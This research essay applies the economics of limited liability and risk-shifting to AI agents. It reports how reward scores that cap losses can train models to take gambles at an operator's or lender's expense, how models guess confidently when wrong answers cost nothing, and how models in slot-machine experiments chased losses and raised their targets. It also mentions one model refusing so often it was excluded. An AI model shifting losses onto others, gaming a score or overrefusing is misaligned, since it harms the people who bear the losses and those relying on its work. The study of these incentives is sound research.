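Banks borrow most of what they lend, so they are a natural place to test these predictions. Mulder and Koudijs (2024), in *Bankers’ Skin-in-the-game and Bank Risk-Taking*, note that today's banks offer no clear comparison group, so researchers have turned to history.

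Between 1863 and 1935, US regulators made many bank shareholders liable for more than they had invested. Under the common rule of double liability, a shareholder in a failed bank could owe an extra amount, up to the face value of the shares. If the borrower in the example had to pay another $10 after a failure, the risky project would be worth ½ × $40 − ½ × $10, or $15, against $14 for the safe one. The advantage of gambling would shrink from $6 to $1, so this borrower would still gamble, though double liability would discourage many other gambles.

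Esty (1998), in *The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking*, compared banks under stricter and looser liability rules between 1900 and 1915. Banks under stricter rules held a smaller proportion of risky assets, and the value of their assets and shares fluctuated less. They were also less likely to move into risky assets when their net worth fell, which is when the theory predicts the strongest temptation to do so. Mitchener and Richardson (2013), in *Does “Skin in the Game” Reduce Risk Taking?*, similarly found that banks whose owners had extra liability used less leverage and made fewer loans per dollar of capital.

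States that chose strict rules may have differed in other ways too. Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021) addressed this by comparing about 4,200 state-regulated banks of similar size in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. Banks with limited liability got into distress 29% more often than banks whose shareholders could owe more than they had invested. The result held up when the researchers used nationally regulated banks, which faced the same rules in every state, to check whether some states had suffered a worse depression. Managers and directors typically owned a lot of their bank's shares, according to *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (2021), a summary of the same research, so the extra liability fell on the people making the decisions.

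*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) tracks individual bankers' liability even more closely, using New England data from 1867 to 1880. New marital property laws reduced what a banker could lose personally if he married after they took effect. Banks run by these men had higher leverage, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were largest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most. A banker's wedding date has little to do with the quality of his bank's borrowers, so this is some of the best evidence that people take more risk when they personally have less to lose.

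Canada seems to have been different. Central Banking's *Weaker shareholder liability need not mean more risk-taking, Riksbank paper finds* reports that Grodecka and Kotidis studied the gradual end of double liability there after 1934 and concluded that reducing shareholders' liability need not lead banks to take more risk. Depositors held their banks to account instead. This fits the theory, in which the borrower's temptation to take risks matters less if lenders are watching and can take their money elsewhere.

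### Companies close to bankruptcy

In theory, risk-shifting should be strongest in companies whose shareholders have almost no stake left. Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, tested this using changes in leverage that came from outside the companies, so that a taste for risk could not explain both the debt and the investments. He found instead that companies reduced the risk of their investments as they approached financial distress.

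The reduction was most common in companies with bank loans, debt that was due soon, and tight financial covenants. A company that must soon ask its bank for a new loan has a reason to look safe, and a covenant can let the bank step in before the owners' stake is gone. Gilje's result therefore suggests that lenders with enough power can suppress the owners' incentive to gamble, not that the incentive doesn't exist. An AI agent's lender may or may not have that power.

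*Empirical Evidence on Corporate Risk‐Shifting* compares companies' operating risk before and after they issued debt and finds that it rose, even after adjusting for changes across each industry. The increase was larger in companies with low credit ratings and in companies that did not issue debt again, which had less need to keep lenders happy. But a company might borrow because it is about to start something risky, so this comparison cannot prove that the debt caused the increase. Gilje's design is less vulnerable to that problem.

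Debt can also lead a company to waste money without gambling. Gilje, Loutskina and Murphy (2020), in *Drilling and Debt*, studied projects at 69 oil and gas companies and found that highly leveraged companies finished projects too early, particularly before renegotiating their debt. This reduced the projects' long-run returns. The companies probably did this because completed projects make better collateral. An agent that had to satisfy its lender might be similarly tempted to sacrifice later profits to make its balance look healthy now.

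### How one forced sale leads to another

A lender that prices a loan correctly charges for its own expected losses, but not for the losses that the borrower's failure causes to other people who hold the same asset.

Suppose four agents each hold $100 of the same token. Their own stakes are $10, $12, $14 and $16, and they borrowed the rest. Their lending platform liquidates a position when only $2 of the stake remains. Bad news then lowers the token's price by 8%. The agent with the $10 stake loses $8 and has $2 left, so the platform sells its tokens.

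If that sale pushes the price down by another 2% of its original level, the total fall is 10%, and the agent with the $12 stake also has only $2 left. The platform then sells that agent's tokens, which lowers the price again, and this repeats until all four agents have been liquidated. The price ends 16% down, although the news justified a fall of only 8%. If the market had absorbed sales slightly more easily, so that each lowered the price by 1%, the second agent would have kept $3 and the platform would have liquidated only the first.

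*Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2009) models how such spirals develop. Traders who would normally buy from a forced seller often use borrowed money themselves. When prices fall, they lose part of their own stakes and can buy less, so each sale moves the price further.

Lenders can make this worse by demanding a larger stake, or margin, when markets become unstable. A holder with a $10 stake in a $100 position just meets a margin requirement of 10%. If the price falls by 5%, the stake falls to $5, which supports a position of only $50, so the holder must sell $45 of the remaining $95. If the lender also raises the margin to 20%, the same $5 supports only $25, and the holder must sell $70. The higher margin protects that lender, but the extra selling hurts everyone else who holds the asset. Margins rose this way in the days after the October 1987 stock market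 crash.

*When Everyone Runs for the Exit* (2009) compares an earlier Brunnermeier and Pedersen model, in which traders all sell at once, with the losses of a common investment strategy between 3 and 14 August 2007. The strategy bought some large US stocks and bet against others, so selling by other investors with the same positions could explain its losses, but a general fall in the market could not.

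Some of what forced sellers lose goes to whoever buys cheaply from them, so the fall in prices overstates the total damage. But in the example, the agent with the $16 stake would have had $8 left after the bad news alone. It lost most of that because other agents had borrowed more, and neither they nor their lender had to compensate its operator.

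## What training and selection do when losses are capped

If a developer trains a model to make profits and the score leaves out part of the losses, training will favour the same gambles that tempt the borrowers described so far. This holds even though an AI agent owns nothing and, unlike those borrowers, cannot be tempted by the prospect of getting richer.

### A score that cannot fall below zero

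Suppose a developer trains a model in a simulator where each attempt is a choice between the safe and risky projects from the section on borrowing, with the same $10 stake and $90 loan. The reward is the borrower's payoff, max(W − D, 0). The safe project scores 14, while the risky one scores either 40 or 0, for an average of 20.

A common form of reinforcement learning compares each attempt's reward with the average and makes above-average choices more likely. If the model starts by choosing each project half the time, the average reward is 17. Safe attempts score 3 below that and risky attempts score 3 above it on average, so training makes the risky choice more common. The average reward then rises towards 20, which leaves the safe project's 14 further below the average. After enough training, the model picks the risky project almost every time, even if it doesn't want money or know what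 a loan is.

If the developer instead uses W − D without the floor as the score, the bad outcome scores −30, the risky project averages 5, and training favours the safe project. The two scores differ only because the first omitted the lender's $30 loss.

A developer could cap an agent's losses in training by accident. An account balance usually stops at zero, so a simulator that uses the final balance as the reward leaves out any loss beyond that point.

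Ending an episode (one run of a training task) early can have the same effect. *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model* (2022) describes the usual convention, which treats an ended episode as a state that never changes and gives zero reward from then on. If the episode ends when the money runs out, unpaid debts don't count toward the score. Whether the final loss counts in full depends on how the developer wrote the simulator. If the risky project fails and loses $40, a simulator that records the project's result subtracts 40, while one that records the change in the operator's stake subtracts only 10.

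Ending the episode also costs the agent any reward it could have collected later, and this pushes it towards caution.

### An agent that can run out of money

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) works out which of these effects is stronger. It uses a "survival bandit", a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payoffs and must stop when its budget reaches zero.

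Let b be the agent's budget and R the payoff of its latest choice. Since the budget cannot go below zero, the most the agent can lose is b, and the reward it receives is:

max(−b, R)

The agent tries to make the sum of these rewards as large as possible over a fixed number of rounds. With budget b in round t, its expected total from then on is:

v_t(b) = E[max(−b, R)] + Σ P(b′) v_{t+1}(b′)

Here E means the average, b′ is the budget after this round, and the sum covers only budgets above zero. The first term encourages gambling because it leaves out losses beyond b, while the second encourages caution because an agent that goes broke collects nothing in later rounds.

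In one of their examples, the agent starts with $1 and chooses between two coins each round. The silver coin always pays $1. The gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, so its average payoff is zero. But an agent with $1 can lose only $1, so a flip of the gold coin is worth ½ × $10 − ½ × $1, or $4.50, to that agent.

The table gives the agent's average final budget for each opening choice, if it plays as well as possible afterwards.

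| Rounds to play | Silver coin first | Gold coin first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $5.50 |
| 3 | $6.50 | $6.88 |
| 10 | $11.00 | $10.00 |

An agent with ten rounds to play is guaranteed $11 if it chooses the silver coin every time. If it starts with the gold coin, half the time the game ends and it misses nine rounds of safe income. With one round left, the gold coin is better for any budget below $8, but an agent with more than that would risk too much of its own money.

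Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more general versions of these results. An agent with a large enough budget picks the option with the highest average payoff. One with a small budget can become risk-seeking when little time is left, judging options by their good outcomes and ignoring how bad the other outcomes are. When a long time is left, it can become too cautious. In another example, an AI assistant loses its user if it annoys them too much. When the user has little patience and the conversation could be long, the assistant asks vague questions worth 1 point on average and avoids helpful answers worth 7, because those carry a small risk of ending the conversation.

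Both kinds of behaviour can hurt the principal, the person the agent acts for, who here is the operator. Suppose the agent flips the gold coin with $1 in its account and loses. The account covers $1 of the $10 loss. If the operator must pay the other $9, the gold coin is worth nothing to the operator on average, compared with $1 for the silver coin. With one round left, the agent still prefers gold. In the earlier examples of borrowing, the operator gained from the gamble at the lender's expense, but an agent with a capped score can gamble at its own operator's expense. The agent and operator can also disagree because they plan over different periods, for instance if the operator wants a business that lasts for years but the agent's task ends on Friday.

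A larger penalty for the bad outcome does not help in this model. If the gold coin lost $1,000 instead of $10, an agent with $1 would still lose only $1. Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose rewarding the safe outcome instead. With one round left, any bonus above $3.50 for the silver coin would make the agent choose it. They prove that this kind of fix works if the safe and risky options have no outcomes in common. Real choices often don't meet that condition. For example, careful and reckless trades may both usually make a profit, so a bonus for profit would reward both. They also suggest making the agent plan further ahead. The more the safe option improves the chance of survival, the fewer extra rounds of planning this takes.

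The result about penalties assumes that the penalty is capped too, but a developer does not have to cap it in training. A simulator can subtract the full $10 from the score even if the simulated account holds only $1. The gold coin then averages zero and is no longer attractive in a one-round game. Counting everyone's losses in the score is probably the simplest remedy when the simulator includes a lender. Counting harm to strangers is harder, because the developer has to anticipate the harm and put a number on it.

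Jarne Ornia and colleagues also described the coin game to five language models and told them to maximise expected returns. With three rounds to play, the three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, chose the gold coin, while the other two chose silver. All five chose silver when there were ten rounds. The reasoning models also switched to silver in the three-round game when the prompt asked for a quick answer. These are only a few answers from models that are now old, and the researchers present them as an illustration. Still, they suggest that a model told to maximise returns can exploit a cap without any training on capped rewards, if it can work out the cap from a description.

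### Having to reach a target

An agent can also have a reason to gamble when it has borrowed nothing. Suppose it must turn $100 into $200 using a game that pays even money and that it wins 47% of the time. Every dollar it bets loses 6 cents on average. If it bets everything at once, it reaches $200 with a probability of 47%. If it bets $1 at a time until it has either $200 or nothing, the probability is:

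1 / (1 + (0.53/0.47)^100) ≈ 0.000006

That is about six in a million. Betting $10 at a time raises the chance to 23%. The more bets the agent needs, the more likely it is to lose its money, because the odds are against it on each one.

Dubins and Savage showed in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965) that the best way to reach a target in an unfavourable game of this kind is "bold play", which means betting everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. However, *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* proves that under some limits on bet size, betting as much as the rules allow is not necessarily best.

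Suppose an agent has $100 and can stake it all on a 47% chance of doubling it. If the agent scores 1 for reaching $200 and 0 otherwise, it will take the bet, even though the bet loses $6 on average, because keeping the $100 scores 0. Once it reaches $200, it has a reason to stop betting, because any further bet can only lower its score. Ending with $190 scores the same as ending with nothing, so a target works like a cap on losses, except that the money lost may all belong to the operator. An instruction such as "double this by Friday" could have a similar effect on an agent that takes it literally. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) reports that language models took more risk when prompted to set a goal or maximise reward.

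### Keeping the winners

Selection can favour gambling even if every agent's score counts losses in full. Suppose an operator gives $100 of its own money to each of 100 agents. Perhaps because their prompts differ slightly, half of them always choose the safe project, which returns $104, and half always choose the risky one, which returns $130 or $60. After one round, about 25 agents have $130, 50 have $104 and 25 have $60.

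If the operator keeps the best 25 agents and replaces the others with copies of them, all 100 will be gamblers, and the average return will fall from $99.50 to $95. This happens even though no agent was trying to take risks.

The result depends on how the operator selects agents. If the operator removes the worst 25 instead, it removes only gamblers. Waiting longer also helps. If the agents reinvest everything for ten rounds, a gambler needs at least eight wins to finish ahead of the safe agents. Only about three of the fifty gamblers will manage that, so the best 25 would be mostly safe agents. But if the operator keeps only the single best agent, that agent is still 94% likely to be a gambler, assuming that the agents' luck is independent.

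A similar problem could arise in training if a developer has a model attempt a task several times and trains it only on the best attempt. If the model makes four safe attempts and four risky ones, and each risky one has an independent 50% chance of beating the safe ones, the best attempt will be a risky one 15 times in 16, however large the losses in the other attempts.

These figures come from arithmetic and assumed odds, not from watching operators choose between AI agents. The nearest evidence comes from fund managers, who compete for a good year-end ranking. A manager who is already going to rank badly has little to lose by gambling. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, studied 334 growth-oriented mutual funds between 1976 and 1991 and found that funds behind at mid-year tended to increase their volatility in the following months more than funds that were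 ahead.

Later evidence is mixed. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) uses daily data, which measure risk over short periods more precisely. Leading funds reduced their annual volatility by 0.42 percentage points relative to funds in the middle, as expected of managers protecting a lead. But trailing funds also reduced theirs, by 0.34 points. A 2001 study by Busse found no evidence of increased risk-taking either. Managers may fear being fired for a large loss more than they value a small chance of winning.

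Fund managers know about the ranking and can react to it, so these studies test whether competition changes behaviour. The mixed evidence weakens the claim that agents that know about a ranking will gamble, but selection can still favour AI agents that take more risk, because keeping the top performers has this effect even if no agent reacts to the ranking.

### Tests on which a wrong answer costs nothing

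It is hard to find public measurements of what happens when developers train agents for profit with their losses capped. But researchers have measured something similar in question answering, where the usual score rewards right answers and doesn't penalize wrong ones.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models state falsehoods with confidence partly because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined used this right-or-wrong grading. Developers who train or choose models for high scores on such tests will favour models that guess.

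Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its chance of being right exceeds some threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points, so a model that is 75% sure expects 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points from answering, the same as from abstaining.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles, with different penalties for wrong answers but otherwise nearly identical settings. Without a penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of between 1 and 5 points, wrong answers fell below 2%. The model still attempted most of the easy puzzles but declined 60–95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20 points, it stopped answering altogether. In a larger model trained on mathematics problems, wrong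 answers also fell, from 11.4% to 2.75%, as the penalty rose from 0 to 10.

Rewarding abstention also works. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes training that gave "I don't know" the same score as a correct answer. On one factual test, the model then abstained on 55.2% of the questions, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

Describing the penalty in a prompt has had much less effect. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 frontier models about penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer, and the models still rarely abstained. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that small open models' average abstention rate rose from 20% to 91% when the prompt limited them to an answer or the words "I abstain". But raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Moon also reports a 2026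 case study in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 75% and 90% they would have scored better by never answering.

An operator who tells an agent to take losses seriously may therefore get less caution than a developer who counts those losses in training. The comparison between answering questions and trading is limited, because a question has a correct answer, while a trade may turn out badly even if the agent chose well. But models trained on a score without a penalty took chances that the same models declined after training with one, and that finding carries over to trading.

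### Why a trained agent might be cautious anyway

Developers seldom train for profit alone. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) fine-tuned an open model, Mistral 7B, on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. The original model mostly described itself as risk-neutral, but after this training 98% of its responses were risk-averse. It also invested less, and telling it to love risk did not easily undo the change. Mistral 7B is small and old by now, so the 98% figure is weak evidence about current models, but the experiment shows that training for good behaviour can also make a model more cautious with money.

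Even training for profit alone does not always make an agent gamble. Nand and Guney (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making*, trained agents to quote prices at which they would buy and sell one simulated stock, and ended each episode if the agent ran out of cash. The agent trained only on profit had long periods in which its reward did not change, apparently because its prices discouraged trade. Another agent, also penalized for low cash and for holding too much stock, earned more. A cap on losses makes an agent gamble only if some available gamble has a large enough upside, and there may not have been one in this small simulation.

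Another objection is that an agent may value what it could do with its resources later. The survival bandit supports this for agents that plan far enough ahead, just as future earnings restrained the borrower in the last section. But the effect depends on the length of the training episodes. If every training task ends within an afternoon, next year's earnings never affect the reward. Some researchers expect capable agents to protect their resources whatever their goals, a claim that comes up again in the section on liability.

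The remaining objection is that language models learn first from human text, so they may copy human attitudes to risk. People often turn down bets that are good on average, and a model that copied them might be too cautious to exploit a cap on losses. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested this by giving 20 models and 360 people the same choices between uncertain payoffs. No frontier model in the main comparison chose much like the people. The closest had a correlation with them of 0.42, where 1 would mean the choices rose and fell together perfectly.

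The frontier reasoning models instead chose much like a risk-neutral decision-maker, which maximises average payoff, with correlations between 0.86 and 1, while the figure for ordinary conversational models was below 0.5. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning makes the difference. The experiment used only three basic pairs of options, and none of the models had real money at stake. The researchers picked those pairs partly because people tend to depart from the average-maximising choice on them. Even so, the result weakens the imitation objection for the models that operators are most likely to trust with complicated tasks. A risk-neutral decision-maker turns down liability insurance in Shavell's model and takes the risky project in the borrowing example.

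Developers can probably change a model's attitude to risk. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) compares several ways of doing this and finds that further training is more stable and effective than prompting. Without such a change, a model may take much the same attitude from one task to another. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), Sun, Min and colleagues gave six models and 100 people tasks in drone navigation, medical triage and investment. Five of the six models ranked in nearly the same order, from most cautious to most aggressive, in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the most aggressive with drones and the most cautious in the other two.

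The models' attitudes also covered a narrower range than the people's. Some human traders hold back when others gamble. That variety may be missing among a thousand operators who run the same model, so if its training favours the risky project, many of their agents could choose it at once.

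## Experiments in which language models choose the stake

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025, revised 2026), Lee, Shin and colleagues gave language models $100 of play money and a slot machine. In each round, a model could bet or stop. Each bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so it returned an average of 90 cents per dollar. Stopping before the first bet and keeping the $100 therefore gave the highest average balance.

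Six models each played 1,600 games with every bet fixed at $10 and another 1,600 in which they could bet any amount from $5 to $100. Each set of 1,600 games was spread over 32 versions of the prompt, and a game ended when the model stopped or went bankrupt.

| Model | Bankrupt, $10 bets | Bankrupt, chosen bets | Average chosen bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | $23.50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | $10.80 |
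| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $44.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | $17.60 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $20.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | $23.80 |

"Addiction" in the title refers only to behaviour that clinicians look for in human gamblers, such as betting more to win back losses. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the models felt any craving.

### Choosing again after a loss

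A model that may bet $100 could go bankrupt more often just because its bets can be larger. To test this, the researchers gave both groups the same maximum bet. One group had to bet exactly that amount or stop, and the other could bet any amount up to it. Three of the models played this version, with a prompt that included every optional instruction and hint.

GPT-4o-mini never went bankrupt when the only bet on offer was $70, but it did in 40% of games when it could bet any amount up to $70. The rate rose from 2% to 56% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 20% to 62% for Gemini, even though all three models chose bets well below $70 on average. Part of the reason is that models often turned down the fixed $70 bet. GPT-4o-mini accepted one in only 36% of games. Refusals can't explain Gemini's result, because it bet in every game under both rules. With the plainest prompt, neither GPT model went bankrupt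 under either rule, so the freedom to choose the stake was not enough by itself to bankrupt them.

A further experiment with LLaMA added one freedom at a time.

| Rule | Bankrupt | Average bet | Rounds played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every bet is $70 | 2% | $67.80 | 1.0 |
| Model picks one bet, up to $70, and keeps it | 5% | $36.60 | 1.9 |
| Model picks a new bet each round, up to $70 | 85% | $30.90 | 15.9 |
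| Model picks a new bet each round, up to $100 | 80% | $31.10 | 15.1 |

The model went bankrupt much more often when it could change its bet after a loss. With that choice, it bet again after every first loss and played about 16 rounds, although its average bet was less than half the $70 it had to stake when the bet was fixed. The researchers attribute the increase to loss-chasing. Another possible reason is that smaller bets made it look cheap to continue. After losing a fixed $70 bet, the model had $30 left and would have had to stake all of it on the next round. A model that could choose its bet might stake $5 instead and lose its money more slowly, over more rounds.

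### Setting a goal

The researchers also gave the six models an investment task. In each round a model could take its money and leave, or choose one of three losing gambles. In the version for the two open models, LLaMA and Gemma, the gambles offered a 50% chance of 1.8 times the stake, a 25% chance of 3.6 times, or a 10% chance of 9 times. All three lost 10% of the stake on average, so the riskier ones offered no higher expected return.

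The models went bankrupt in about 19% of games with a plain prompt and in 36% with an instruction to set their own target. An instruction to maximise reward left the rate at 19%, although the same instruction raised bankruptcy in the slot machine game. Setting a target raised GPT-4o-mini's bankruptcy rate from 16% to 50% but barely changed Gemma's, which stayed at about 11%.

In 25–37% of the games in which a model set its own target, it raised the target during play instead of keeping it as a stopping point. In one game, GPT-4o-mini doubled its money to $200 and then aimed for at least $500.

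### Were the models optimising?

According to the optimisation account in the last section, an agent gambles because its score leaves out some of the losses. In these experiments every loss counted, because a model could not bet more than it had and so could not push a loss onto a lender. Every bet also lowered its average balance. These bankruptcies therefore don't show models exploiting a cap on losses. If anything, they show models failing to maximise, especially in the slot machine games where the prompt told them to.

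The effect of goals fits the account better, because a target can give an agent a reason to accept bad odds. But the models mostly made moderate bets, when bold play would have given them a better chance of reaching a target. Having a target seems to have made the models more inclined to gamble without making them good at reaching it.

The models gambled partly because they had not worked out the odds. When the researchers told them that the game lost money and that stopping at once was best, bankruptcy rates in games where the models chose their bets fell from 32% to 2% for Gemini and from 15% to zero for Gemma. LLaMA's rate fell only from 82% to 47%.

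The models may also have picked up gamblers' habits from human text. After four losses in a row, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that they suggested "a potential cold streak", although each spin was independent. To test whether the models were copying examples in the prompt, the researchers added a sample game in which the player either kept raising the stakes or played cautiously. The player who raised the stakes led to clearly more bankruptcies in only one of six comparisons among the three commercial models tested. The models probably weren't just copying the prompt, then, but they may still have learned these habits in training.

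In the two open models, the researchers also measured how internal activity differed between rounds with unusually large bets and rounds with unusually small ones. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it was choosing raised the bets, and removing it lowered them. Adding a different pattern, which predicted how aggressively the model would bet, had no effect. A developer could therefore build a monitor that detects risky betting without having found what causes it.

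### Do current models still gamble?

All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, the money was not real, and the best move was always to stop. Operators give agents tasks in which some risks are worth taking, so a model that does badly at a slot machine might still do well at buying stock. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with current frontier models, but several 2026 studies measure those models' attitudes to risk.

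In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a smaller guaranteed amount, and found the point at which each model switched to the guaranteed amount. A risk-neutral model should switch at around 10 tokens, which this test measures as about 9.5 because it offers only whole tokens. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49.

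Most older models could also calculate the average, but the details of a scenario more often led them away from the option with the higher average. In six of the seven model families that Mikaelson and colleagues compared, the newer model chose that option more often. This agrees with Ge and colleagues' earlier finding that reasoning models choose much like a risk-neutral decision-maker.

A model that calculates the average payoff and acts on it would not play the slot machine if it knew the odds, so the behaviour that Lee and colleagues found is probably much weaker in such models. But the same model would take the risky project in the borrowing example if it counted only the operator's money. Better arithmetic can therefore encourage gambles whose losses fall on a lender, even though it prevents gambles that are bad for the operator.

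Some current models are more cautious. Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in 6 of 13 realistic scenarios. In one, it turned down a pension investment with a higher average return. Its stated reasons included that the teachers who would bear a loss had not agreed to the risk, though a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its choice. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also cautious in that scenario. Claude Opus 5's successor, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer so often that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. In a scenario about its own autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the certain option came first.

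Models can also become more cautious as the bet grows. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the average payoff was $10, but gave up about 8% of the average payoff for certainty when it was $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10% at $10 and 24% at $10 million. An agent tested with $1,000 may therefore be more cautious when it later manages millions.

Models were more cautious in experiments that used other methods. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments, such as one with a 5% expected return and another with a 12% expected return but twice the spread. All twelve were risk-averse. The models had to answer with a single token, roughly one word, so they could not write out a calculation. That may explain part of the extra caution, since Mikaelson and colleagues found early GPT models closer to risk-neutral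 when they could reason before answering. The strength of a model's preference also changed when Buchanan and Foster reordered the options or added a clearly worse one.

These tests may not predict how an agent handles real decisions. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) tested 54 models and compared 547 people with the 29 models that answered capably and consistently enough. The models were slightly more risk-averse than the people and varied less. They often treated small lotteries as maths problems, and their lottery choices did not predict how risky their advice was on real dilemmas, such as whether to change careers. Their answers to a personality-style survey, with questions about activities such as skydiving, predicted the riskiness of their advice better. The near-neutral results from token gambles are therefore weak evidence about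 how the same models would run a business.

### When someone else bears the loss

A test of limited liability has to change who bears the loss and keep everything else the same. No such experiment with language models appears to have been published. Jarne Ornia and colleagues described a coin game to five models. They capped the loss in every version and varied only the number of rounds and the style of answer.

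Mikaelson and colleagues varied who would receive the tokens. Five of the nine models chose differently depending on the recipient, and all five were most cautious when choosing for a person. Kimi K3 switched to the certain amount at 9.60 tokens when choosing for itself and at 7.76 when choosing for a person. Claude Opus 5 switched at 9.10 and 7.98, while GPT-5.6 Sol made no distinction. The same recipient always took both the gains and the losses, so the experiment didn't test what a model does when its operator would win and a lender would lose.

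*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) comes closer, with a simulated bank run in which language models played the depositors. Of those without deposit insurance, 81.3% withdrew their money, compared with 34.5% of those with it. As economists would expect, the models were more willing to leave money in a shaky bank when someone else would cover the loss. However, they were deciding whether to escape an existing risk, not whether to create one, and the insured and uninsured groups may have differed in other ways. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) deals with a related problem, in which an agent puts too little effort into work whose rewards the whole team shares.

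The projects from the borrowing example would make a cleaner test. An agent would put $100 into either the safe project, which returns $104, or the risky one, which returns $130 or $60 at even odds. Only the terms on which it held the $100 would change.

| Arrangement | Operator expects from safe | Operator expects from risky |
|---|---|---|
| Operator put up all $100 | $104 | $95 |
| Operator put up $10 and must repay the $90 loan in full | $14 | $5 |
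| Operator put up $10 and the lender can claim only what is in the account | $14 | $20 |

The last two prompts could differ by a single sentence about what happens to the unpaid debt. If a model chose the safe project when the operator owed the full debt and the risky project when the lender's claim was limited, limited liability would have caused the switch.

A model that chose the safe project both times might be protecting the lender, or might just be risk-averse. To tell these apart, the researchers could also offer it a choice between a certain $14 and a 50% chance of $40, with no lender involved. A model that took this gamble but refused the risky project would probably be giving weight to the lender's loss.

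The prompt would also have to specify whose money counts. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), groups of models decided how much to contribute to prevent a shared loss. Most contributed about a fair share even when there was no risk, but most of them contributed less in that case when told that only their own payoff mattered. A good test would therefore compare three prompts: maximise the operator's money, maximise everyone's combined money, and no stated aim. The third would show what an agent does when its operator has not considered the lender.

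Researchers could then vary the operator's own stake. A model that maximises the operator's average payoff should switch to the risky project when the stake falls below $22, while a more cautious one would switch at a lower stake or never. After the model chooses, researchers could ask it for each party's expected payoff, which would help to separate deliberate risk-shifting from bad arithmetic. Some runs should also give the agent an account and an ordinary purchasing task, so that it must find the loan terms itself and is less likely to treat the choice as a maths problem.

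## AI agents trading with borrowed money

Nobody seems to have run the test proposed at the end of the last section, but AI agents have traded with leverage for more than a year, and some of the companies behind them have published records. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed. It describes six months of activity by two fleets of agents that DX Research Group ran in 2026.

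### Two fleets

The first fleet traded real money without leverage. In February and March 2026, users put ether, a cryptocurrency, into 3,505 accounts called vaults, each with its own agent. For 21 days, the agents bought and sold 12 memecoins, tokens with no business behind them. Users could write instructions and adjust five settings, such as trade size and appetite for risk, but only the agents could choose trades. All the agents ran on the same model.

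Only 16.2% of the vaults made a profit, and the median vault lost about half its value. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees, so an agent that moved its whole balance into a token and back 15 times would have lost half of it even if prices had not changed. There was no lender, so the users who had provided the money bore the losses.

The second fleet used leverage, but mostly with simulated money. Between June and August 2026, around 100 agents at a time traded perpetual futures on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange. A perpetual future is a contract that follows the price of an asset and has no end date. Traders can hold one with leverage by putting up a deposit, called margin. Most accounts started with $10,000 of simulated money and traded at live prices. Six users also traded with real money, in positions of $14 to $2,000. Barton and colleagues analyse the simulated and real trades together.

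By late July this fleet had lost $217,000, mostly on paper. It would have lost $148,000 even without fees. Over four days in August, its agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of Hyperliquid's retail traders.

### The same leverage in calm and wild markets

Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by volatility, which they measured as the spread of hourly price changes over the day before each trade.

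| Market when the agent entered | Hourly volatility | Median leverage | Median position | Share liquidated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest sixth | 0.31% | 5x | $3,500 | 0.7% |
| Second | 0.49% | 5x | $4,000 | 2.2% |
| Third | 0.70% | 5x | $5,000 | 4.6% |
| Fourth | 0.94% | 5x | $5,140 | 3.9% |
| Fifth | 1.22% | 5x | $5,405 | 3.6% |
| Wildest sixth | 1.75% | 5x | $5,000 | 4.3% |

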